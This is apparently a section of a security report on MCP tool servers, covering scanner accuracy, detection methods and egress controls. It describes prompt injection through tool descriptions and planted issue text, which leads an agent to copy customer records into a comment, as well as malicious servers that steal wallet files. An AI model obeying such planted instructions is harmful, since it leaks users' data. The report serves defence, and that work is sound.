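An allowlist requires each organisation to list its servers one by one. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) proposes that each server publish a short signed document stating its identity and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. Before the first tool call, the host checks that the document was signed with a key it already trusts, that the key's owner is authorised to vouch for that class of data, and that the class is high enough for the task. If the document lists particular web hosts, the server must be on one of them. The host then applies a separate list of the tools the agent may use on that server and blocks the rest. A failed check stops the connection in strict mode and produces a warning in permissive mode.

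Metere, whose company ships the system, tested it with a language model that generated 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents. The system rejected all of them. This is reassuring about the implementation, but an exact-match list and a digital signature should reject such inputs by design. An earlier round of tests was more informative because it exposed a flaw in how the system tied a document to a web host, which Metere then fixed.

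The tests don't check whether a server with a valid document is safe. The document contains a version number but no hash of the server's code, so an operator could change the code and keep the document. Metere states that the proposal doesn't stop an admitted server from misusing the tools it is allowed to offer. Public servers also don't publish these documents yet. Metere's own example, Google's Gmail server, is admitted through an exception that relies on a signed extension from Metere's company. For now, the list of permitted tools is the more useful half of the proposal, since a host can apply it without the server operator's cooperation.

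### Risks of the scanner itself

A fleet scanner reads files on every employee's machine, and some of those files contain passwords and keys. Bumblebee reads configuration files that may hold credentials but leaves the values out of its records. Runlayer doesn't upload the raw files, and it removes anything that looks like a secret from the command lines of running processes. An organisation should check that its scanner also removes secrets from arguments in configuration files, because people sometimes put keys there.

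The inventory can also reveal a lot about the employee. Runlayer looks for meeting recorders, dictation apps and tools that feed people answers during live conversations. It collects the list of extensions from every browser profile on the machine and stores even those unrelated to AI, though it doesn't display them. It doesn't read browsing history, recordings or transcripts. But someone who uses a work laptop for personal things might not expect their employer to have this list, and an organisation that only wants to find tool servers has little reason to collect it.

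Some scanners also run the servers they check. A local server's tool descriptions may not be stored in any file, so scanners usually get them by starting the server and requesting them. Snyk's *Agent Scan* does this by executing the commands in the configuration file. If one of those servers is malicious, the scan runs its code, possibly on a machine where nobody had ever started it. The scanner shows each command and asks for consent first, and Snyk states that it never starts a server the user has declined. An unattended scan has nobody to give consent, so it needs an option that skips the question and starts every server. Snyk's scanner also sends tool names and descriptions to the company for analysis.

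Perplexity made Bumblebee read-only to avoid setting off malware. It doesn't even run package managers to list what they have installed. As a result, it can't obtain tool descriptions, so it can't detect tool poisoning. Other scanners fall in between. SafeDep's runs AI command-line programs to get their version numbers, which is a smaller risk but still executes whatever file has the expected name. Cisco promises that its scanner never executes tools, but a buyer should still ask whether it starts servers to obtain their descriptions.

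To avoid most of this risk, an organisation can build the inventory with a read-only scan of all machines. The security team then starts each unfamiliar local server once, in a disposable sandbox with no real credentials, to read its tool descriptions. Snyk likewise recommends a sandbox for untrusted configurations. If the fleet has 40 copies of Ana's search server, the team would start one in the sandbox instead of 40 on people's laptops. The copies may differ, though, so the team should install and test each distinct version the scan found.

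## How well scanners recognise a dangerous server

When a fleet scan finds an unfamiliar server, the organisation has to decide whether it is dangerous. An organisation with hundreds of servers can't have a person read all their code, so it will want software to make the first judgement.

A dangerous server may be malicious, meaning somebody built it to do harm, or vulnerable, meaning it contains an honest mistake that an outsider could exploit. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for agent skills, and it matters as much for servers. A security team should remove a malicious server at once, but it can often keep a vulnerable one running until a fix arrives. A scanner may be good at finding one kind and nearly useless for the other, and most published accuracy figures cover only one.

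### Four detection methods

The simplest method is the version matching that Perplexity's Bumblebee does, which finds only releases that somebody has already identified as bad.

Pattern rules search tool descriptions or source code for suspicious text, such as a phrase that instructs the model to hide something from the user, or a function that runs shell commands. They are fast and give the same answer every time, but they can't determine the text's purpose. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) found no single feature of a tool description that marks it as malicious. Classifiers trained on whole descriptions did better than keyword rules because they could use context.

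A language model can also take context into account. Deleting files is normal for a file manager but suspicious for a weather server, and a model can usually distinguish the two if it is given both the description and the code. It can still treat a harmless mismatch between them as a threat. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that such a mismatch may simply come from out-of-date documentation. Many scanners combine methods. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, describes Cisco's scanner as combining pattern rules with a language model's judgement.

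The fourth method, taint analysis, traces untrusted input through the code. It starts where outside data enters, for example at the file name that an agent passes to a tool, and follows that data from function to function. It raises an alert if the data reaches a sensitive operation, such as a shell command, without an adequate check. Some scanners then run the server to confirm that the input reaches the operation.

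Taint analysis is designed for vulnerable servers. A malicious server that copies a password file at start-up may not use any outside input, so taint analysis would have nothing to trace. To catch such a server, a scanner has to look for behaviour that doesn't fit the server's purpose, either in the code or during a test run. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), two deliberately dangerous JavaScript servers each got a risk score of 0 from code analysis, but 65.3 and 60.7 from sandbox runs.

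A test run can also miss a server that becomes malicious later, like the one in the demonstration the NSA describes. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) reports a real campaign that used a similar delay.

### Tests on malicious servers

In an early test in 2025, Zhao and colleagues ran two popular open-source scanners on 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 classes of attack. They made the servers with a generator they had built, which assembles them from ready-made parts. One scanner, mcp-scan from Invariant Labs, looks for suspicious patterns in tool descriptions and for risky flows of data between tools. The other, AI-Infra-Guard from Tencent, uses a language model to inspect the configuration and source code. The researchers counted a detection only if the scanner identified the actual attack.

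mcp-scan detected 4 of the 120, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It largely ignores the other parts of a server, so most of the attacks were in places it didn't examine. AI-Infra-Guard's results depended heavily on where the attack was. (In the table, resources are data that a server offers for reading, and prompts are request templates that a user can select.)

| Location of the attack | Servers AI-Infra-Guard detected, out of 10 |
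|---|---|
| Start-up code | 10 |
| Resource code | 10 |
| Prompt code | 10 |
| Launch configuration | 8 |
| Tool code | 7 |
| Resource output | 7 |
| Prompt description | 5 |
| Tool description | 4 |
| Tool output | 2 |
| Server name and description | 0 |
| Resource description | 0 |

The scanner found 45 of the 50 attacks in code or configuration, but only 18 of the 60 that relied on misleading text. It also did poorly on the remaining class, misleading prompt output. Its results were unstable because they depended on a language model. Each scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes. At those rates, scanning 2,000 servers once, one after another, would cost about $1,000 and take about two weeks.

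These figures are rough. The generator drew on small pools of parts, including only seven malicious start-up snippets, so the ten servers in a class were probably variations on a few attacks. AI-Infra-Guard also ran on GPT-4o, which is now far out of date.

Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, retested both scanners alongside a third, MCPScan (a different product from mcp-scan), and their own detector, Connor. They used 134 malicious servers and 130 harmless ones, which let them measure both recall (the share of malicious servers flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless servers flagged). They then ran all four tools on 1,672 servers from public marketplaces. The false positive rate below is calculated from the precision and recall they report.

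| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate | Marketplace servers flagged | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-scan | 58.2% | about 39% | 212 | 0 |
| MCPScan | 69.4% | about 24% | 577 | 2 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 91.0% | about 21% | 165 | 2 |
| Connor | 91.1% | about 1.5% | 9 | 2 |

mcp-scan seems to have improved enormously since the earlier test, but much of the gain probably comes from the scoring. Huang and colleagues counted any alert from mcp-scan as a detection, whatever it was about. By that standard the scanner also flagged about 39% of the harmless servers, so an alert from it told the user fairly little. Some of its false alarms came from harmless descriptions that contained suspicious words. Others were warnings about data leaks that were possible in theory but never happened when the server ran. AI-Infra-Guard's improvement is more convincing, since it had to report a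 high-risk problem, and this time it ran on GPT-5.

Unlike the other three, Connor infers what each tool is supposed to do, gives a simulated agent tasks that use the tool, and has a language model compare the tool's behaviour and code with its purpose. When the researchers removed the component that interprets the code, recall fell from 91.1% to 28.4%.

Connor had an advantage in this test because its developers also built 114 of the 134 malicious servers. Connor missed 9 of the 20 from other research groups. Huang and colleagues consider 8 of those 9 out of scope because the servers returned false information or leaked only dummy data. But false information might matter to an organisation that relies on a server for stock prices.

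The marketplace results are the most useful part of the study, since nobody planted anything there. One of the two malicious servers was a PDF reader with hidden code that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. The public vulnerability database OSV now lists the server's package, so a simple version match would catch it today. The other was disguised as a to-do list. Its output contained instructions that led the model to call a second tool, which stole cryptocurrency wallet files.

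Two is a minimum, however. Huang and colleagues describe manual checks only for the servers that Connor flagged, so the other tools may have found malicious servers that nobody confirmed. The sample also left out every server that needed extra configuration, such as an API key, and those servers often have the most valuable access.

### Tests on vulnerable servers

Kraishan checked the accuracy of the pattern rules behind the registry census by manually reviewing 294 of the scanner's findings, 42 from each of seven classes of weakness. In this sample, the scanner's precision, the share of findings that were real problems, was 56% overall and ranged from 17% for command injection to 93% for unpinned dependencies.

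The gap exists because a rule can check directly whether a file names an exact version, but it can't tell from a pattern where a shell command's text comes from. Whether the command is dangerous depends on that source. Correction lowered the share of scanned servers that appeared to have a command injection flaw from 1.06% to 0.18%.

The 56% precision figure weights every class equally, but the scanner raises some kinds of alert far more often than others. If each class is weighted by the number of servers flagged, precision is about 68%. Kraishan also read 120 files that the scanner had passed and found real problems in two. One person did all the labelling and counted undecidable cases as false alarms, so the true precision may be somewhat higher.

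Taint analysis should do better on command injection because it follows data through the code, but general-purpose tools perform poorly on MCP servers. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, collected 32 confirmed vulnerabilities in published servers. CodeQL, a widely used code analyser, found 1 of them, Semgrep found 8, Snyk Code 10 and MCPScan 11. The researchers' own tool, MCP-BiFlow, found 30. The main difficulty is identifying which functions an agent can call, because developers register their tools in many different ways and an analyser may not recognise the registration.

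Tracing on its own still produces many false leads. MCP-BiFlow reported 549 groups of suspicious paths in 15,452 servers, and Hou and colleagues confirmed 118 vulnerabilities. Reviewers rejected 216 of the groups in the first round, 122 of them because the user's input didn't control where a request went. The researchers caution that the ratio of about one in five isn't a direct measure of precision, because they deliberately set a strict standard for confirmation.

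*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows taint analysis with a test run to confirm suspected vulnerabilities. The taint analysis finds a suspicious path and identifies the tool it belongs to. A language model then writes an ordinary-sounding request meant to make an agent call that tool with a harmful value, and a test agent carries out the request on a monitored copy of the server. If the value doesn't get through, the system revises the request and tries again. It reports a vulnerability only if it detects a concrete effect.

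The researchers compared it with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 harmless ones.

| Scanner | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0% | 7.7% |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 24.6% | 73.1% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 43.1% | 63.8% |

The false negative rate is the share of vulnerable servers that a scanner missed. Cisco's scanner checked tool descriptions, which rarely reveal a flaw in the code and can make a powerful but legitimate tool look unsafe. MCPSafetyScanner probes running servers without reading their code, so it often failed to reach the vulnerable function.

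The comparison favours VIPER-MCP. It had already discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers, so it was likely to find those again. If it did find all 67, its ten misses were among the other 63, and its false negative rate on vulnerabilities that other people had discovered was about 16%. That is still far better than either rival's overall rate. The servers labelled harmless could still have had kinds of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't look for, so a rival that correctly reported one would have been marked wrong.

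The results of the confirming run also depend on the model it uses. VIPER-MCP found 120 of the vulnerable servers with GPT-5.4, but no more than 88 in a separate comparison of mostly smaller models. It found almost none when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored the requests, because the model refused to help with what looked like an attack.

VIPER-MCP wouldn't catch most malicious servers, because it examines only flaws that an agent can reach by calling a tool, which excludes malicious start-up code, for example. *FlowGuard* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle more broadly, using test runs to confirm problems in code and a language model to assess descriptions and returned text. On a benchmark of 1,880 cases, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.879 for command injection and 0.942 for file access.

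Language models are getting better at reviewing code without this machinery. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) introduces a Snyk benchmark on which Claude Code's security review, using Opus 5, had a recall of about 75%. The run cost about $80, took under three hours and found 81 known vulnerabilities. It also reported 24 issues that weren't on the benchmark's list, some of which may be real. The benchmark contains ordinary vulnerable software, so the result is weak evidence about malicious servers. But it suggests the older figures for model-based scanners understate what a current model could do.

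### Recall against false positives

A scanner's developer can usually raise recall by making the scanner flag on weaker evidence, but this also causes more false alarms. The largest test of this trade-off covers agent skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for them. The numbers don't transfer directly to servers, because most of what a scanner reads in a skill is prose. The closest equivalent in a server is the text of its tool descriptions.

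In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined public collections into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills and trained simple text classifiers on part of it. When the test skills came from the same collections as the training skills, the best classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless ones. On collections not used in training, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones, apparently because it had learned to treat unfamiliar writing as dangerous.

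Three ready-made scanners did no better on the same unseen collections:

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained text classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco's skill scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.55% |

SkillFortify flagged harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones, so on this test an alert was evidence that a skill was harmless. The other two scanners raised few false alarms, but only because they rarely flagged anything. However, all three were given only each skill's main instruction text, without its scripts, and SkillSpector ran with its language model turned off.

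Newer work suggests that the trade-off is less severe for a scanner that checks its own findings. Gandhi and colleagues built a scanner that compares each suspected problem with the evidence in the skill before reporting it. In their tests, this step cut the false positive rate from 33.5% to 4.6% while recall stayed at 96%. On a public set of 556 skills, the scanner reached 95.9% recall with a 4.2% false positive rate. These results come from the scanner's own developers, who didn't repeat the test on unseen collections that had exposed the text classifiers' weaknesses. They did run the scanner on 1,587 skills from popular code repositories, where three analysts confirmed 53 of its 59 findings. This check is valuable despite its small size, because nearly all reported scanner results come from test sets.

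### Why most alerts about malicious servers are false

A false positive rate of 4% or 5% sounds low. Whether it is low enough depends on how rare malicious servers are.

Suppose an organisation scans 2,000 servers, of which 4 are malicious, with a scanner that has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate. These numbers are only illustrative, but the share of malicious servers is close to the 2 in 1,672 that Huang and colleagues confirmed. The expected numbers of alerts are:

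- true alerts: 4 × 0.80 = 3.2
- false alerts: 1,996 × 0.05 = 99.8

The security team gets about 103 alerts, and only 3 of them point to dangerous servers. Precision is about 3%, even though the scanner classifies roughly 95% of all servers correctly.

The same scanner would have a much higher precision, 94%, on a typical test set, where about half the servers are malicious. Connor's precision fell in the same way, from 98.4% on the researchers' test set to 2 out of 9 in the marketplaces.

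A scanner with 80% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.16% for half its alerts to be right. Most published tests are too small to show a rate this low. VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on 130 harmless servers, but its true false positive rate could still be about 2%. To be reasonably confident of a rate below 0.16%, researchers would have to run a scanner on nearly 1,900 harmless servers without a false alarm.

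Vulnerable servers are much more common, so with the same error rates a much larger share of alerts are correct. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of the scanned servers have a high-severity weakness. In a fleet of 2,000, that would be 152 servers. A scanner with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag about 122 of them and 92 servers without such a weakness, for a precision of 57%. A vendor's single precision figure for "dangerous" servers may therefore mostly reflect its results on vulnerable ones.

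### Triage

At half an hour per alert, 103 alerts would take one person more than a week. An easy way to reduce this is to add a second check between the scanner and the analyst. If that check removed the same share of false alerts as the validation step did for Gandhi and colleagues, about 14 of the 100 false alerts would remain alongside the 3 true ones, and an analyst could finish in a day or two. This assumes that the step works as well on servers as on skills, which nobody has shown.

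The alerts also differ in strength of evidence. A match with a known malicious release should come first, followed by harmful behaviour observed in a sandbox. A language model's warning is stronger evidence if it points to a line of code that an analyst can check. Kraishan recommends that findings from imprecise rules, such as those for command injection, go through data-flow analysis before a person sees them.

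Alerts about changes to tool definitions need to be kept separate from alerts about suspected malware, because an analyst who sees the two mixed together will soon ignore both. AppSec Santa's *MCP Server Security Audit 2026* (2026) ran mcp-scan on 33 servers and got 37 findings, of which 33 were changes to tool definitions, most of them harmless.

Regular rescans add to the work of reviewing alerts. If a harmless server had an independent 5% chance of being flagged in each monthly scan, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alert within a year. Pattern rules avoid this because they produce the same result on the same files, but a language model may not. The team can record each dismissed alert with a hash of the files, and review it again only if the files or the reasons reported by the scanner change.

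### Automatic blocking

An exact match with a confirmed malicious release is enough evidence to block a server automatically. A match with a vulnerable release usually isn't, because the flaw may be in a feature nobody uses, and blocking the server stops everybody's work at once. Unless attackers are already exploiting the flaw, it makes more sense to upgrade the server automatically or give its owner a deadline to fix it.

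Other alerts are harder to act on automatically. In the example above, blocking every flagged server would stop about 31 harmless servers for each malicious one. That could still be worthwhile if a malicious server, left running until an analyst got to it, would do more than 31 times as much damage as a wrongful block. If somebody has just asked to install a server, a wrongful block means a day's wait, so it is sensible to hold the server until a person has looked at it. Wrongly blocking a server that a whole department uses does much more harm, so the organisation would do better to restrict that server's connections and credentials during the review.

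Kraishan suggests a similar division for software builds. The rules for unpinned dependencies and for servers that pass on a caller's access token are precise enough to justify stopping a build. Unlike an employee whose server suddenly disappears, the developer sees the failure immediately and can fix it.

A clean result is useful but limited evidence that a server is safe. In the example, a server chosen at random has a 1 in 500 chance of being malicious, compared with about 1 in 2,400 for one that the scanner has passed. The real improvement is probably smaller, because several of these scanners are free to download and an attacker can test a malicious server against them before publishing it. Recall measured on researchers' own examples doesn't account for this.

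## Restricting where a tool server can send data

Some malicious servers get past the scanner, but an egress policy can still limit the harm they do.

### One outgoing connection

Stacklok's *Who are your MCP servers talking to?* describes a small test of ToolHive, the company's software for running tool servers in containers (isolated environments for running a program). A server that fetches web pages had permission to contact only `stacklok.com`. The tester asked an agent for one page from that site and one from Anthropic's.

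The server had no direct route to the internet. Settings in its environment pointed it to a proxy, a program that opens connections on its behalf. For the first page, the server asked the proxy to connect to `stacklok.com` on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The proxy found the host and port on the allowlist, looked up the site's numerical address, connected to it and relayed the encrypted data. For the second page it found no match, so it returned a refusal and never contacted the site. The proxy logged both requests, shown here in shortened form with units added:

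```
449 ms   TCP_TUNNEL/200   10451 bytes   stacklok.com:443
  0 ms   TCP_DENIED/403    3786 bytes   www.anthropic.com:443
```

The log records the host, the outcome and the amount of data, but not the content, which the proxy could not read.

In this design, the policy check comes before the name lookup. With a simple firewall, the server looks up the name itself, so the firewall has only a numerical address to check. A lookup can also carry a little data out, so ToolHive gives each server a controlled lookup service. The proxy Anthropic built for Claude Code's sandbox checks again after the lookup and refuses a permitted name that leads only to local addresses, such as the user's own machine or the address where a cloud machine collects its credentials.

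### Default deny and a list for each server

An attacker can register a new domain in minutes. Default deny blocks that domain from the start, while a list of known malicious destinations blocks it only after someone has identified it.

Each server needs its own allowlist. Suppose an organisation runs 20 servers and each needs two hosts that no other server uses. If the servers shared one list, a compromised server could contact all 40 hosts instead of only the two it needs.

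Some servers need no connections at all. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, had a language model read the code of 296 popular servers and list the permissions each one required. Outgoing network access was on the list for 83.1% of them, so about one server in six could run with no network. (On 48 servers that the researchers also checked by hand, the model's lists agreed with theirs on 96.5% of the entries.)

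For narrower control, NVIDIA describes a sandbox that allows a connection only if the destination and the program making the connection both match a rule. This helps when several programs share a sandbox. It wouldn't distinguish a hijacked library from the server that loaded it, because both run as the same program.

Buyers should check what a product allows when nobody has listed the permitted destinations. According to Stacklok's *Network isolation*, ToolHive isolates every server by default, but a server without its own profile gets a default profile that permits all web traffic. The hosting platform in Obot's *MCP Server Egress Control* likewise treats a server with no listed domains as unrestricted unless an administrator changes the setting. A simple test is to request an unlisted site from inside the server's container and confirm that the request fails.

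### Where to enforce the rules

| Point of enforcement | What a rule can match | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Host firewall | Addresses, ports and sometimes programs | Cloud services change addresses, and many servers run as the same program |
| Container network with a proxy | Host names and ports, plus individual requests if the proxy decrypts them | Software that ignores the proxy settings can't connect |
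| Kubernetes network rules | Groups of containers, address ranges and ports | No domain names, and no log of blocked connections |
| Cloud egress gateway | Domain names, sometimes separately for each server | Covers only servers running in that cloud environment |

A host firewall, which is part of the machine's operating system, can control local servers only coarsely. Every JavaScript server that `npx` starts runs as Node.js, so a rule for Node.js applies to all of them. Bühler and colleagues avoid this by giving each server a container with its own firewall. Their system looks up the permitted host names once, when the server starts, and allows only the resulting addresses. If a service later moves to a new address, the server can't connect to it until somebody restarts the server. The firewall also can't distinguish between websites that share an address.

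A proxy can check the name itself, but only if the server's software uses the proxy. Many database clients don't, and in ToolHive their connections fail. This is safe, but a user who needs such a server has to switch off the allowlist for it, and the organisation would particularly want to restrict a server that reads a company database.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, has built-in network rules, described in its *Network Policies*. An administrator can block all outgoing traffic with a few lines of configuration, but this also blocks name lookups, which then need their own rule. Rules can only add permissions, so one careless broad rule undoes several narrow ones. The rules have no effect unless the cluster has a network plugin that enforces them.

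Kubernetes users need an additional tool to filter traffic by domain name. Obot turns each server's list of domains into rules for a commercial cloud firewall, which then allows only encrypted web traffic to those domains. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for running agents on Kubernetes, blocks traffic by default, except for DNS lookups and connections to the agent gateway and a short list of outside hosts.

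### What an MCP gateway misses

An MCP gateway carries messages between agents and tool servers. It can refuse a call, hide a tool or record what the agent asked for. But when a server contacts its online service, it opens an ordinary network connection from the machine it runs on. That connection doesn't carry MCP messages, so it bypasses the gateway.

With Docker's *MCP gateway*, for example, the agent runs in a sandbox and can reach its tool servers only through the gateway. But the gateway starts local servers outside the sandbox, directly on the user's machine, and Docker warns that they can use that machine's files and network.

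Restrictions on the agent have the same gap. GitHub states that the firewall for its cloud coding agent covers only processes the agent starts through its command-line tool, and doesn't apply to MCP servers. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, while local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. An organisation that turns on either one could reasonably but wrongly believe it has restricted its tool servers. *Egress Control for AI Agents*, a practitioner's guide, recommends sending the servers' own traffic through the same proxy as the agent's, with a much shorter list of allowed destinations for each server.

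### An issue-tracker server

Suppose Ana's team uses a server for its issue tracker, which is at `acme.tracker.example`. In ToolHive's format, the server's network profile might be:

```json
{
  "network": {
    "outbound": {
      "insecure_allow_all": false,
      "allow_host": ["acme.tracker.example"],
      "allow_port": [443]
    }
  }
}
```

Ana asks for the open bugs, and the server fetches them from the tracker. Meanwhile, a hijacked library in the server tries to send the server's environment variables to an unknown host. Later the agent reads an issue that contains a planted instruction and follows it, copying customer records from another server into a comment. The library could also use the server's access to the tracker to post the environment variables as a comment.

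| Event | Destination rule | What passes through an MCP gateway |
|---|---|---|
| The server fetches the open bugs | Allows it | The agent's call and the server's answer |
| The library contacts an unknown host | Denies and logs it | Nothing |
| The agent puts customer records in a comment | Allows it | The call, including the comment's text |
| The library puts environment variables in a comment | Allows it | Nothing |

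The rule controls only which hosts the server may contact. Fetching the bugs and posting either comment all use an encrypted connection to `acme.tracker.example` on port 443, so no list of hosts could allow the bug query and block the comments. The rule stops an attacker who needs the data sent to their own machine, but not one who can read comments on the tracker. Real attackers have used permitted services to get data out in this way.

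The harm depends on who can read the tracker. If only employees can, the customer records have moved between internal systems, which is bad but recoverable. If customers can read it too, the records are public.

Destination rules also protect better when the permitted host belongs to one customer. One of Stacklok's sample lists contains `acmecorp.atlassian.net`, one company's Atlassian site, so a server with that entry can't write to another customer's site. The default list for the GitHub server permits everything under `github.com` and `githubusercontent.com`, where anyone can have an account. A hijacked library could therefore write to a repository that the attacker owns, and Anthropic warns that allowing such broad domains can let data be sent out. The GitHub server needs these domains unless the company hosts its own copy of GitHub under its own domain name. Destination rules are therefore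 weakest for the big shared services, which are also among the most useful to connect.

### Rules for requests and accounts

A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply rules to each request. The most useful parts of a request to check are the path, which identifies the item on the site, and the method, which usually distinguishes reading from writing.

Zarov, Course and colleagues built such a proxy for the sandboxes in which they train AI agents (*Avalon-M1*, 2026). Filtering by host alone had proved too coarse. Some programming tasks needed a public package registry, but it also served later versions of the project the agent was supposed to repair, and those versions already contained the fix. The researchers kept the registry on the allowlist and blocked the paths to that project.

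If Ana's team only reads issues, a rule that allows only read requests to the tracker would block both comments. If the team needs to post comments, a path rule could confine those comments to one project but wouldn't restrict their text. Some services use the same method and path for every operation, so a rule based on these can't separate reads from writes.

The proxy can also examine the text of outgoing requests. *Egress Control for AI Agents* suggests looking for keys, long encoded strings, and requests far larger than usual, but it reports no detection rates. These checks would probably detect the environment variables more reliably than customer records that read like an ordinary comment, because many keys have a recognisable format.

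Decryption also helps a proxy block connections to unlisted hosts. Anthropic's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default and relies on the host name that the program supplies. The company warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach an unlisted host. But a decrypting proxy handles every customer record and password in readable form. The guide recommends logging the size and hash of each request and saving the full text only when the proxy blocks something or an investigator asks for it.

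Account-level rules need no decryption. If the server's account on the tracker can only read issues, neither the agent nor the library can use that account to post a comment. The rules work wherever the server runs. They don't stop a library from using the attacker's own credentials on a shared service, although a broker that adds the approved credential at the proxy can make that harder.

Neither kind of rule fully stops an agent from carrying data from one server to another, as it did with the customer records, because each server contacts only the destinations on its list. Errico and colleagues conclude that network isolation gives limited protection here. An MCP gateway could help more, because the comment's text passes through it and it could hold the call until a person approves it.

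### Tests of protection, speed and breakage

There are few measurements of how well egress rules work for tool servers. The most direct come from Bühler and colleagues, who ran four servers containing known attacks or flaws inside their restricted containers. Two servers switched to a different host while running, and the firewall blocked both attempts. The other two attacks succeeded. One used a poisoned description to redirect cryptocurrency transfers through a permitted connection, and the other exploited a flaw in how a server queried its own database. These results fit the issue-tracker example, but four hand-picked cases can't show what share of attacks a policy would stop.

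The same researchers found that the container and firewall slowed servers only slightly, adding up to about 0.4 seconds at startup and, on average, less than a millisecond to operations such as reading a file or fetching a page. A user waiting several seconds for a model's answer wouldn't notice the delay. The tests didn't cover a proxy that decrypts and examines each request, which requires more processing.

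The available sources list what network restrictions can break, but they don't give failure rates. Anthropic lists most database drivers, plain SSH connections and Docker among the tools that fail in its sandbox. GitHub warns that network restrictions can affect package installation, API calls and preview servers. There also seems to be no published count of attacks that an organisation noticed because its policy denied a connection, so the argument for treating denied connections as a warning sign is based on how the control works, not on recorded detections.

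### Building an allowlist

A server's documentation often leaves out some of the hosts the server needs. *Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends watching what the server contacts. In *Who are your MCP servers talking to?*, Stacklok explains how to make the proxy log every connection without blocking any. A research test environment described in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) records the outgoing requests of eight servers, including their parameters. The team should use test accounts at this stage, because nothing yet stops data from leaving.

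Someone then has to read the log and work out why the server needs each host. If the server was already compromised, the log will also include the attacker's host, and a tool that automatically turned the log into an allowlist would allow traffic to that host.

The next step is a trial in which the proxy checks requests against the draft list but only records those it would have denied. The proxy that Zarov and colleagues built has such a mode, and so does the cloud platform described in Databricks' *What is serverless egress control?*. The trial should be long enough to include rare tasks. If a server contacts a billing service on one day a month, a two-week trial will miss that day slightly more than half the time.

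Teams can also start by blocking all connections and then allow hosts as denials come in, which Stacklok suggests for servers whose network needs are unknown. This is safer because no data leaves in the meantime. It can take several rounds, though, since a server that fails at its first connection never attempts the second.

Once the list is in force, people need to find out quickly when it has blocked something. Zarov and colleagues return a refusal that states the reason, so that a program fails at once instead of hanging. When GitHub's firewall blocks a connection from its coding agent, the agent adds a warning to the proposed code change (GitHub, 2025). The reviewer, who knows what the task was, can then judge whether the connection made sense.

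Some of these denials will lead to requests for exceptions, and the organisation has to decide who may grant them. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a list for the whole organisation and a setting that controls whether each repository's administrators may add to it. By default, the administrators of each repository decide for themselves. Keeping the list in version control next to the code, as the practitioner's guide advises, means that somebody reviews each new host. An expiry date on each exception would also help, since a host needed for one project can otherwise stay on the list for years.

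Once a server's traffic has become stable, any new denial should be investigated. If Ana's tracker server has contacted one host for six months and then tries another, the cause may be a new feature, a usage-reporting function in an updated library, or a hijacked release. The connection should stay blocked until somebody finds out which, and that requires a persistent log. Kubernetes' own network rules don't produce one, and when Stacklok introduced ToolHive's network isolation in 2025, the proxy's log existed only inside its container.

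### Launchers and package registries

A launcher complicates these restrictions because it downloads code when the server starts. StepSecurity recorded the connections during one run of GitHub's coding agent. While the tool servers were starting, a Node.js process downloaded ten packages from the npm registry, including the MCP development kit and a browser-automation library.

A server like this might fail to start if the allowlist leaves out the registry. Once the registry is on the list, the server can usually contact it for as long as it runs, although it needs access for only a few seconds. Anyone can publish to a public registry, so a hijacked server could use that access to download more malicious code. A host rule that permits downloads may also permit uploads.

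One solution is to use two policies. Zarov and colleagues prepare a sandbox under a wide policy and switch to a narrow one before the agent's first command. The switch also closes every connection the wide policy had allowed. Bühler and colleagues similarly install the server's package before turning on the firewall. But the narrow rules don't restrict code that runs during installation. The library in Microsoft's invented case copied environment variables at that stage, so the organisation should withhold the server's credentials until the narrow policy is in place.

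Freezing a server removes the package registry, one of the broadest entries, from its allowlist, because the server's packages are already on the machine and it starts without a launcher, as Corelight's five test servers did. The machine that builds the frozen copy still needs the registry, but it doesn't need Ana's credentials.

### Laptops, remote servers and the open web

Local tool servers on laptops are the hardest to restrict. Browsers on the same laptops need the web, so an office-wide proxy can't deny all traffic by default. The restriction has to apply to each tool server individually.

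Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* describes a sandbox that can restrict where local servers send data on macOS and Linux, but not on Windows. Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference* says each server can have its own network permissions. However, VS Code automatically approves tool calls from sandboxed servers. If Ana's tracker server were in the sandbox, she would lose the prompt that might have stopped the agent from posting customer records in a comment, and the domain rule would still allow the comment. Giving up the prompts in exchange for the sandbox makes more sense for a server that needs no network access or can only read.

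For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests running the whole application in a container or virtual machine, which also contains its local servers. Those servers would then share one set of network rules unless someone separated them further. On a laptop, ToolHive can give each server its own list of allowed destinations if the user has container software and starts the servers through ToolHive. It would be sensible to start with the servers that hold the most valuable credentials.

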